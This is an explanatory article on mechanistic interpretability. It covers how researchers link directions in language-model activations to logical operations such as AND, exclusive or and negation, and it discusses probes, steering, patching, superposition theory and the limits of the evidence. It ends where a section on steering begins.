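# Matching directions inside language models to logical operations: what the evidence shows and where it stops

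## What it means to match a direction to a logical operation

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each word or word-piece that might come next. In the process, it computes many long lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent and how the model's weights (the numbers set by training) turn one list into the next. A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and some researchers report that particular directions in such spaces correspond to logical or algorithmic operations, such as "not", exclusive or, a step of deduction, or the addition of two numbers. The meaning of such a report depends on what the researchers measured.

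### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a list of numbers for each one. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, the running activation at that token's position. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

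A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head scores the current and earlier positions, applies a linear transformation to the contents of each, and adds the sum, weighted by the scores, to the residual stream. The MLP, which consists of neurons, then works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that a neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. In many models the weighted sum also includes a constant called the bias. A common choice for the nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As shorthand, researchers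 say that a neuron "reads" along its input weights and "writes" along its output vector.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. Each head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the logits can be split into a sum with one term per component. This sum can mislead because a late component's output depends on what earlier ones wrote. A large term shows which component added to a score, but not where the model computed it.

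### Directions, features and superposition

A direction is a fixed vector in activation space, and the amount of an activation that lies along it is a single number. In the best-known example, from word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Researchers use "feature" for a property, such as gender, that an activation represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found the word hard to define and offered three working definitions, but they defined a linear representation exactly: each feature has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature. They add that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from feature values to activations is linear. This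 matters for logic because a direction can carry the value of "a and b" even though no weighted sum of a and b equals it.

The idea that networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong form covers all features, and its weak form covers only some. The strong form faces counterexamples. For instance, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) argues that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Counterexamples can't refute the weak form, because it claims only that some features are linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that every such claim specify one model, one place inside it, one feature and one set of inputs. Its example is a small network that predicts moves in the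 board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the network's activations to identify whether a square held a white or a black piece, and accuracy reached only 62 to 75 per cent. When they labelled the pieces "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy on the same network rose to 99 per cent. A search for a "not P" direction could likewise test for the wrong feature, because the model may instead represent something related, such as whether the sentence as written is true.

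A thousand-dimensional space can hold only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the use of these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced it in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. A network kept only the two most important features when the features were often active together. When most features were zero on most inputs, it stored additional ones, but with interference, meaning that one active feature made others appear faintly active.

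Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret, and the usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large set. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the sum as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where x is the activation, b a constant vector, each d a learned direction, and each f(x) its strength on this input, which is zero for most directions at any one time. Training penalises reconstruction errors and also the total of the strengths. From a layer of 512 neurons and eight billion recorded activations, Bricken and colleagues learned sets of between 512 and 131,072 directions. The training makes no use of what later layers do with a direction, and for that reason Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* predicts that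 methods of this type will tend to yield "features of the activations, not features of the model".

### Operand, signal, result and function

The sentence "Paris is not in Germany" negates the proposition P, "Paris is in Germany". One direction in the model may encode the operand, which is the truth value of P. Another may encode an operation signal, which is 1 when the sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise. A third may encode the result, which is the truth value of the whole sentence. A researcher who finds any one of these might reasonably call it a "negation direction". Negation itself is the rule that takes the operand and the signal to the result, which the model's weights and nonlinearities implement.

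Meeting this rule can require a nonlinear computation, as negation shows. Let p be the truth value of P, and let n be the negation signal, which is 1 when the sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise. If every sentence contained a "not", the result would always be 1 − p, and a later layer could get it from the direction for P by reversing a sign. But ordinary text also includes plain sentences, so the result has to be p when n is 0 and 1 − p when n is 1. This is exclusive or, which no weighted sum of p and n can produce. A sum that gives 0 when both are 0 and 1 when either alone is 1 must give 2 when both are 1, instead of the correct 0. Two neurons are enough, since ReLU(p + n) − 2·ReLU(p + n − 1) is correct in all four cases. Adding the signal direction to an activation sets n to 1, but the truth value flips only if later weights combine n with p in a way like this.

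In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) make the same distinction for models in general. Activations represent information, while weights read it, transform it and write the result. Finding a feature in the activations does not show which weights create or use it.

### A neuron that computes AND

The smallest complete example is a single neuron. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that ReLU(a + b − 1) equals "a and b" whenever a and b are each 0 or 1. Suppose two perpendicular directions in the residual stream carry a and b. A neuron that reads both with weight 1 and has a bias of −1 then writes "a and b" along a third direction, d.

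| a | b | a + b − 1 | Amount written along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the neuron writes to d, the value along d is 1 in the last case and 0 in the other three, so a 0 does not show which of the three cases produced it. No property of d makes it a direction for AND in particular. Two neurons that compute ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1), which is "a or b", could write along the same d. The original neuron would write a + b there if its bias were 0 instead of −1. The neuron is an AND gate because of its equal input weights, its bias, and the cut that ReLU makes at zero.

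Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer can compute many ANDs at once with shared neurons, provided that only a few inputs are 1 at any time, so real models need not use a separate neuron for each pair of inputs.

### How researchers gather evidence

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train to predict a property from activations. High accuracy on inputs outside its training set shows that the activations contain information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe is not part of the model's computation.

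Steering is an intervention in which the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction in the activations while the model runs, then observes the output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that directions can shift between layers or languages and are rarely exactly perpendicular, so pushing along one feature tends to disturb others.

Ablation means removing a component's output, or the part of an activation that lies along one direction, and measuring what the model loses. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider it slightly more principled to substitute the average value than zero, because zero has no special meaning for the model. They also caution that an ablated attention head can look less important than it is, because other heads sometimes compensate for it. In one case they cite,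 these backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. To find where a model processes the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves an activation. The researcher then inserts it at the same place in the Colosseum run and checks whether the score of "Paris" rises relative to "Rome". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any effect comes from that difference.

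When a researcher tests a logic gate by copying values between runs, the result depends on the direction of copying. Suppose a = b = 1 in the intact run and a = b = 0 in a second run. If the researcher copies a from the intact run into the second, an AND neuron receives 1 and 0, so its output stays at 0 and a looks irrelevant. Copying a from the second run into the intact one changes the output from 1 to 0. For an OR gate, the first copy changes the output and the second does not. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that copying from the intact run shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying into it shows what is necessary to maintain it.

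### Five questions for judging a claim

1. Can the value be read from the activations?
2. Does changing it change the model's behaviour?
3. Does behaviour change as the operation predicts, on every combination of inputs?
4. Which weights compute the value, and which use it?
5. How much of the behaviour does the account cover, and do rival accounts fit as well?

A successful linear probe does not by itself show that the model has computed the operation. In the AND neuron example, the rule "a + b is greater than 1.5" picks out the last row of the table, so a probe for "a and b" would score 100 per cent on the residual stream before the neuron had done anything. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, makes the same point about image models, where a probe can "discover" a dog detector in a layer that holds only the parts of a dog. Hänni and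 colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a weighted sum must come within a small error of the true value on every input. Before the neuron, the best possible sum is a/2 + b/2 − 1/4, which is off by a quarter in every row. After the neuron, the reading along d is exact. Exclusive or fails even the looser probe test before the computation, because no straight line separates its two 1s from its two 0s. A successful probe for exclusive or is therefore better evidence that something nonlinear has happened upstream, though it still does not show that the model uses the result.

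Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a representation forms from the claim that later computation depends on it. Only experiments that alter the representation can test the second claim, and even these can mislead. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when a steering vector reliably shifts behaviour, this shows only that the vector can be used to control the behaviour. The vector may mix several concepts, or work by a route that the model does not normally take. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates such a route, in which an edit changed the output as intended by activating a parallel pathway that had been dormant. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore calls for controls specific to the variable under test, since an activation can affect the output whatever it represents.

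Testing every combination of inputs distinguishes one operation from another. Two yes-or-no inputs allow sixteen functions, one for each way of filling in the four rows of a truth table. An experiment that compares only a = b = 0 with a = b = 1 can find the change expected under AND, but the same change is expected under OR, a alone and b alone. The size of an intervention also matters. If a researcher pushes a up to 2 while b is 0, the neuron computes ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1, and the rest of the model proceeds as if both inputs were 1, although AND should give 0. Interchange interventions, which swap the supposed carrier of one variable between runs, are the most systematic way to check what an operation predicts.

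Research on the weights is younger. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe that interpretability has uncovered much of the structure in representations but made little progress on how parameters and nonlinearities compute with them. Their method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another, much as the AND neuron does. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Cao and colleagues, who tie each piece to a feature in the activations, worked on single matrices from larger models of up to eight billion parameters. To check whether the pieces made sense, they gave a language model four text examples on which a piece was active and one that belonged to another piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from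 Google's Gemma-2-2B, it chose correctly 62 per cent of the time with their pieces and 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, with pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. So the method that is furthest along on a whole small model does not yet work on larger ones without changes.

Claims most often go beyond the evidence on coverage and rival explanations. Bricken and colleagues say a good set of features should explain a substantial share of what a layer does, as well as having understandable triggers and matching effects. Finding one circuit that reproduces a behaviour does not rule out another that does so equally well, and Joshi and colleagues list treating "a circuit" as "the circuit" among the field's common errors. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that about half the claims could be read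 as stronger than the evidence allowed. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings, because some readers take verbs such as "encodes" to imply causation and others take them to imply correlation.

### What full interpretability would require

To interpret a model fully by this standard, researchers would have to answer all five questions for every part of the network, on any input it might receive. For negation, they would have to identify the directions that carry the operand, the signal and the result, the weights that combine them, and the later weights that depend on the result. They would also have to show that nothing else in the model does the same job unnoticed. Bushnaq and colleagues state the standard precisely as four conditions. The pieces of an explanation should add up to the model's actual weights. As few pieces as possible should matter on any one input.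 The pieces that matter should be enough to reproduce the output even when an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. Each piece should be simple. The third condition is the strictest because it excludes explanations that hold only when the rest of the network compensates for what they leave out.

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue a full understanding of models. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* acknowledges that nobody has a watertight definition of this goal, but argues that progress can be measured, for instance by replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and checking whether the model still performs well. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure success on a practical task.

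## Reading logical values and functions out of activations

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks found that linear probes can read the exclusive or of two features from a model's activations even when the features have no apparent connection, such as whether a sentence starts with "Alice" and whether it contains "not". Marks had expected the probes to fail on such pairs. A linear probe can read an exclusive or only if the model has already applied a nonlinear operation to the two inputs, so the probes should work only where the model has a use for the result. Hänni and colleagues and Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, treat the finding as a possible side effect of the way networks compute. If it is, a model can contain a readable direction for a logical operation that it never uses.

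### The exclusive-or experiments

The main experiment used Meta's LLaMA-2-13B and 3,000 short statements about where cities are, half of which contained "not". Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, so each one had three yes-or-no properties: whether it started with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks recorded the residual stream, a list of 5,120 numbers, in layer 14 at the final full stop of each statement. Marks then trained the probes on 80 per cent of the statements and tested them on the other 20 per cent.

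Probes for exclusive ors of these properties reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. A statement with "not" is true when its plain version is false, so "contains 'not'" XOR "is true" equals the truth value of the plain version. That value would be useful for processing negation because it is the operand. "Starts with 'Alice'" XOR "contains 'not'" has no obvious use, yet a probe could read it too. In a variant, Marks used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and a probe could again read the exclusive or of the two word choices.

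Marks also split the statements into two groups, plain statements and statements with "not", and subtracted each group's average activation from every activation in that group. After this, a linear probe cannot tell the two groups apart. Probes for the exclusive ors still worked, so they did not depend on the direction that separates the groups.

In these experiments, a probe has to score above 75 per cent to show that it detects exclusive or, because an ordinary probe can read OR, which matches exclusive or in three of the four rows of the truth table. Marks tested what training contributes by shuffling the numbers inside each of LLaMA's weight matrices, which erases what the model learned but keeps many statistical properties of the weights. Probes on the shuffled model could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they scored no better than 75 per cent on the exclusive or of the two.

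Other researchers had less success. One used a different model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, with the speaker's name and the sentiment of the review as the two features. Probes for each feature alone scored above 90 per cent, but probes for the exclusive or never got past 75 per cent at any layer, a score they could reach by computing OR instead. The researcher had low confidence in this result. Another group tried Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, and beat 75 per cent only in the last layer and only at step 16,000 of training. The effect is strong in LLaMA-2-13B on short, uniform sentences, but these attempts give little reason to think it holds for every pair of features in every model.

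### How an AND makes exclusive or readable

If the four combinations of a and b are the corners of a square, exclusive or is 1 at two opposite corners, which is why no straight line can pick them out. Now suppose that the activation also carries "a and b" along a third direction. The corner where both inputs are 1 then sits above the plane of the other three, and a flat surface can separate the 1s from the 0s. The exact formula is

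a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

| a | b | a AND b | a + b − 2(a AND b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A model that computes only "a and b" therefore makes exclusive or readable as a by-product. Marks gives the example of a model that recognises Michael Jordan by combining "first name is Michael" with "last name is Jordan". A probe could then identify people who have exactly one of the two names, although the model may never use that information.

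AND is not special here. Let g be any quantity that depends on a and b, and write g₁₀ for its value when a = 1 and b = 0, and so on. Then

g = g₀₀ + (g₁₀ − g₀₀)a + (g₀₁ − g₀₀)b + δ(a AND b), where δ = g₁₁ − g₁₀ − g₀₁ + g₀₀

If δ is not zero, rearranging gives "a and b" as a weighted sum of g, a, b and a constant. All sixteen logical functions of two yes-or-no inputs can then be written as weighted sums of the same terms. So one nonlinear combination of a and b makes every logical function of them readable. A successful probe for "exclusive or" therefore does not show that the model computed that function in particular.

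Even a slight combination of a and b can make their exclusive or readable. Suppose a model represents a along two directions, and its strength along the second drops from 1 to 0.9 whenever b is on. The difference between the two readings is 0.1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so multiplying it by ten gives "a and b". This also multiplies the noise by ten. When δ is small, the exclusive or signal is therefore faint, and a probe needs clean data or many such differences to average over.

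### Rival explanations

Random nonlinear layers might scramble their inputs enough that some direction fits exclusive or by chance. The shuffled LLaMA is evidence against this, because its layers were still nonlinear but its exclusive or was not readable. Another researcher sent lists of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers and found that the exclusive or of two entries became readable only when the list contained many copies of each. This agrees with the example above, where the model had to write *a* more than once. Trained transformers may store features more redundantly than shuffled ones, but nobody in that discussion measured whether they do so enough to make exclusive or readable.

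A related explanation is that useful computations interfere with each other. An attention head that helps carry both a and b may carry a more weakly when it is also carrying b, and a neuron used for both can saturate, with a similar effect. The representation of a then shifts slightly but systematically with b, which makes δ nonzero. Marks gave most weight to a different version, in which a probe adds up many features that the model computes for other purposes, each slightly correlated with "a and b". Marks was not satisfied with this version, because near-perfect accuracy would require either a great many such features or a few with very little noise.

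The model may also compute exclusive ors because they are useful. Early layers run before it is settled which combinations later layers will use, so computing many of them in advance could save work. Exclusive or is clearly useful for handling "not", since negating a proposition requires it. It's harder to see how "true" XOR "banana" would be useful, though the model may compute such combinations indiscriminately.

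Exclusive ors can also combine three or more features, and the number of combinations doubles with each new feature. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that making all the exclusive ors of n features readable takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most about 24 features. So even if the model computes exclusive ors indiscriminately, it can't represent every exclusive or of its features.

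These explanations lead to different predictions. If interference is the cause, exclusive ors should get easier to read as a network packs in more features. They should also appear in a network whose weights a researcher wrote by hand to compute something else. If a probe is adding up other features, removing those features should remove the exclusive or. If the model uses the exclusive or, some later weights must take it as input, and removing its direction should change the model's behaviour. Marks's experiments only involved reading activations, so they don't show whether the model uses the exclusive or.

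How much activations vary along exclusive-or directions is indirect evidence about whether the model computes these values for a purpose or as a by-product. Suppose a probe for the feature *a* is trained on data in which *b* is always 0. There, *a* and "*a* XOR *b*" are the same, so if the activations vary equally along both directions, the probe gives them equal weight. On new data with *b* = 1, the two are opposites, so their contributions cancel and the probe's accuracy falls to chance. Real probes usually generalize better than that, which suggests that the exclusive-or direction is usually weaker. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked on "Bob" statements, although one trained on plain statements did less well on those with "not". Marks also ranked the directions of LLaMA's activations by how much the activations varied along them. "Not" appeared on the first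 direction and "Alice" on the third, but their exclusive or appeared only from the sixth onwards. Such weak variation is consistent with a by-product, but also with a quantity that the model computes for a purpose and seldom needs.

### Universal AND: computing many functions with shared neurons

The theory of computation in superposition concerns how many such functions a layer can compute. Hänni and colleagues study a task they call Universal AND. A network receives m yes-or-no inputs, at most s of which are 1 at a time. For every pair of inputs, some weighted sum of the network's activations must equal their AND to within a small error ε. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, like the AND neuron described earlier, so 100 inputs would require 4,950 neurons.

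Their design uses far fewer neurons when m is large. Each neuron reads a small random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both input 3 and input 7 gives a readout of "input 3 and input 7". If both inputs are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If input 3 is on but input 7 is off, a neuron outputs 0 unless its subset contains another input that is on. This is rare because few inputs are on at a time, so the average stays near 0.

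The number of neurons this takes grows roughly as log⁸m/ε², which for very large m is far smaller than the number of pairs, about m²/2. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it is of little use for small networks. For m = 100, log⁸m alone is about 200,000, while one neuron per pair would take only 4,950. If the inputs are in superposition, the required width rises to about √m/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Deeper circuits also need extra layers to correct errors between steps, since small errors would otherwise grow from layer to layer.

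Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights computes the AND of any pair of inputs without being designed to. For a given pair, the neurons can be divided by whether their weights on the two inputs have the same sign or opposite signs. When both inputs are on, the same-sign neurons have larger outputs on average after the ReLU, so subtracting the opposite-sign average from the same-sign average gives a positive number. When only one input is on, the sign of the other weight makes no difference and the averages cancel. They suggest that this could explain Marks's exclusive ors, and they warn that a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the concept. The shuffled LLaMA counts against this explanation, because it is close to a random network and failed the test. But the theorem assumes that each input arrives cleanly on its own line, and activations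 that have passed through many scrambled layers may not meet that condition.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, set a lower limit on the size of network needed for a related task. The network must compute a chosen list of k ANDs and deliver the results in superposition, ready for another layer. The core of the proof is a counting argument. There are at least k! different ordered lists, and networks that compute different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain about k log k bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights. With a fixed number of bits per weight, n must therefore be at least about √(k log k), or roughly 4,500 neurons for a million ANDs if the constant factor is 1. Storing k features without computing anything from them could take exponentially fewer neurons, a number proportional to log k, which for a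 million features is about 20 times some constant.

Adler and Shavit also give a design that comes close to the limit. In most realistic cases, it routes each input into channels for particular outputs, and these channels share neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, notes that thresholding makes this design's outputs exact, so such layers can be stacked, whereas the errors of an approximate readout can accumulate. The results differ in what they require of the outputs and in which weights they count, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

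| Result | Task | Main assumptions | Neurons, apart from constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, designed weights | Every pairwise AND of m inputs, readable to within ε | Few active inputs, one line per input, large m | log⁸m/ε² |
| Hänni and colleagues, inputs in superposition | The same | Few active inputs, specially chosen input directions, large m | √m/ε², times logarithmic factors |
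| Hänni and colleagues, random weights | The same | Few active inputs, one line per input, normally distributed weights and no bias | 1/ε², times logarithmic factors |
| Adler and Shavit, lower limit | A chosen list of k ANDs | Two active inputs are enough, square weight matrices, fixed number of bits per weight | At least √(k log k) |
| Adler and Shavit, design | The same, with exact outputs | Few active inputs, a fixed number of layers | √k log k |

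None of these designs gives each operation its own neuron. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron contributes to the AND of every pair in its subset, and the AND of any one pair is an average over many neurons. The weights of that average still define one direction per AND. But such a direction exists for every pair, whether or not any later computation uses it, so finding one for a particular pair is weak evidence about that pair's role in the model.

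### What trained toy networks do

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. Newgas trained small networks on Universal AND, usually with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons. The inputs were not in superposition, and a large trainable layer read out the results, so only the number of neurons was limited. The networks solved the task in a way that matched none of the theoretical designs. Every neuron was connected to every input with one of two weights, typically around 0.1 or −0.25, and contributed to every output. This was true even when a network had enough neurons for each pair of inputs to have a separate one.

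For any two inputs, v₁ and v₂, the neurons fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both, class B1 has it only for v₁, class B2 only for v₂, and class C for neither. With a bias of 0.05, and with all other inputs off, Newgas calculates these outputs:

| Neurons | Both inputs off | Only v₂ on | Only v₁ on | Both inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
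| Class B1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class B2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted sum in the last row equals AND exactly, although no single class of neurons acts as an AND gate. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each class reduces it. Because the four classes respond differently, other weights can give any other logical function. For example, exclusive or is (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C).

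The weights in these sums may explain why a probe for a single feature usually doesn't pick up the exclusive or. Reading one input requires class weights no larger than 4, but reading the exclusive or requires a weight of −13.3 on class C. Probe training normally penalises large weights, so it favours the single feature when either would fit the data. Newgas notes that some penalties and mixtures of neurons could reverse this preference. This explanation is more specific than the remark that exclusive-or directions are faint, but it comes from a network trained on AND, not a language model.

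Newgas also uses an estimate to explain why training prefers the dense solution. More connections bring each neuron more noise, but they also give each AND more neurons to average over. With s active inputs and d neurons, the variance of the error scales as s²/d for the dense solution and as s/√d for the sparse design of Hänni and colleagues, ignoring logarithmic factors. Dense circuits therefore do better when few inputs are active. The estimate relies on approximations that Newgas does not prove, and the trained networks drop this solution as more inputs become active. From about ten active inputs out of 100, some of them output 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which is no longer a logical operation. Others leave the first layer at its random starting values and depend on the readout.

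A network whose first layer stays frozen at random values produces a similar pattern of readouts, and two-valued weights reduce the error only by a constant factor. Newgas therefore offers a second interpretation of the results, in which a weighted sum can read any Boolean function of sparse features, with some error, if the layer stores those features in sufficiently random directions. Under this interpretation, the readout performs much of the logic, and a researcher who uses a linear probe is supplying the readout.

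Other toy networks have behaved differently. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their channel scheme in small networks after ordinary training. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises a dispute over a separate task, in which 50 neurons have to apply ReLU to 100 sparse inputs. Bhagat and colleagues argued that the usual training produces networks that mostly rely on a flaw in the set-up and compute little in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then changed the training loss to penalise large errors more heavily and obtained networks that do compute in superposition, with each feature spread over a small set of neurons. Whether a toy network ends up sparse or dense depends on the task, the loss and the number of active inputs. These results don't show which arrangement large language models use, but they do make "one neuron per operation" a poor default assumption.

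### Kinds of reasoning step in hidden states

Universal AND concerns functions with exact truth tables, but researchers who look for reasoning operations in large models often mean something looser. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the step-by-step solutions that models write before answering a mathematical problem. They divided the text into eight kinds of step: extracting given facts, translating them into formulas, breaking up the problem, recalling a rule, deduction, algebra, arithmetic and stating the final answer. GPT-5 labelled the steps, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76 per cent of a sample of 84.

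The main analysis covered Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B. For each kind of step, the researchers compressed the activations and computed the direction from the average of all other steps to the average of that kind. They then scored new steps by how far their activations extended along that direction. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a step of the right kind scores higher than a step of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. The kinds were easiest to separate in the middle layers.

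Wording and position are the obvious rival explanations, since a sentence that begins with "therefore" is likely to be a deduction or a final answer, and final answers come last. The study compared three sources of information, the first of them being position alone and the second a classifier that sees which words occur but not their order:

| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
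|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The advantage over words alone was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.041. The score for Qwen3-8B was still 0.919 on steps that contained words typical of a different kind of step, and it ranged from 0.916 to 0.973 among steps at similar positions in a solution. When the researchers compared steps with similar wording but different labels against steps with the same label but different wording, the typical activation followed the label for all eight kinds, though the result was statistically clear for only five. Directions from Qwen3-8B also scored 0.938 and 0.948 on two other sets of problems without retraining. The density of digits was harder to rule out as an explanation for the arithmetic result. Among steps full of numbers and symbols, arithmetic scored 0.51 on a stricter measure, where chance was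 0.20, the smallest margin of the five kinds tested.

These controls make it unlikely that the directions merely track a few words. But GPT-5 assigned each label by reading the text, so any model that reads the text well should be able to recover the labels, even if it didn't write the solution. The comparison with word counts shows that the hidden states reflect context, as one would expect of a language model. Showing that they reflect what the model is doing beyond what the text describes would require a baseline model that reads the same text well.

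Jeong and colleagues also prevented the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before the step, and the activation moved away from the direction for that kind of step. The activation's alignment with the direction therefore depends on earlier context, but the test does not show that later computation depends on the direction. In solutions with wrong answers, the kind of step remained easy to identify even when the step contained an error, with a score of 0.955 against 0.971 for sound steps from the same solutions. The direction for "deduction" thus marks a passage as deductive whether or not the conclusion follows. It is at most an operation signal, and the study does not identify the weights that carry out a deduction. Jeong and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic and did not test whether steering along the directions changes the reasoning.

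A direct test of operators would examine how a model combines "yellow" and "circle" when it applies the rule "yellow or a circle, but not both". *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models*, a 2025 Brown University thesis, describes such a test. The model infers a rule from labelled examples in its prompt, and interchange interventions test whether it computes exclusive OR as a single operation or builds it from AND, OR and NOT. The results section for this experiment reads "[To be completed]", so the thesis adds no evidence about operators.

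The thesis's preliminary experiments instead test whether a small Llama 3 model uses the same internal rule to classify an object and to state the rule in words. For the rules "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", patching changed the classification but never changed the stated rule along with it. Forcing the opposite classification into the text changed the stated rule about 90 per cent of the time. The model seems to have produced a rule to fit the classification already in the text. The patching experiment was run only once per rule, on a model that the thesis describes as too small for the task.

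### Controls for probes

Training a probe on shuffled labels tests how well the probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the statements. Marks's probes had about 2,400 training statements and 5,120 numbers for each one. With more numbers than examples, a weighted sum can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Only accuracy on statements outside the training set is therefore informative, and a probe trained on shuffled labels should fall to chance there. This accuracy can still mislead if the data is split badly, which is probably why some probes on the shuffled LLaMA scored below 50 per cent. If half of all statements about India are true and the training set happens to get most of the true ones, the test set gets most of the false ones. A probe that has learned to label statements about India as true then does worse than guessing. Putting all statements about a country in the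 same set would avoid this.

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one shows what training has added. If a probe works equally well on random weights, its success reflects the input and the architecture. The theorem on random layers shows that this can happen even for nonlinear functions such as AND. The comparison also needs the right baseline, which for exclusive or is the 75 per cent that OR achieves. More elaborate methods need the untrained control too, because researchers have fitted the maps used in some interchange interventions to untrained models.

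Testing a probe on new wordings and formats helps show whether it has found the property itself or something that accompanies it. A direction for "not", for example, is easy to decode, but the presence of the word is enough to explain that. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction, one for induction (generalising from cases) and one for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. But each type came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have been recognising the benchmark. When the researchers removed from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the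 response, accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected by chance.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation comes entirely from format, but their experiment shows only that the original 100 per cent accuracy was uninformative. The labels for benchmark and type of reasoning matched exactly, so removing the information that predicted one also removed the information that predicted the other. Accuracy would have collapsed even if the model did represent types of reasoning. To find out whether the model distinguishes deduction from induction, researchers would have to pose both in the same formats and on the same topics, then test the probe on a format left out of its training.

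If a probe passes all of these tests, the trained model's activations contain a value that a weighted sum can read across different wordings. The tests do not identify which function the model computed, because once the activations contain two inputs and one nonlinear combination of them, a weighted sum can read all sixteen Boolean functions of those inputs. The tests also do not show that later weights use the value.

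## Adding or removing a direction: negation and validity

Steering can test whether a direction affects the model's output, which probes do not show. Negation suits this test because adding one word negates a sentence, so two prompts can be otherwise identical.

### Making a direction from matched prompts

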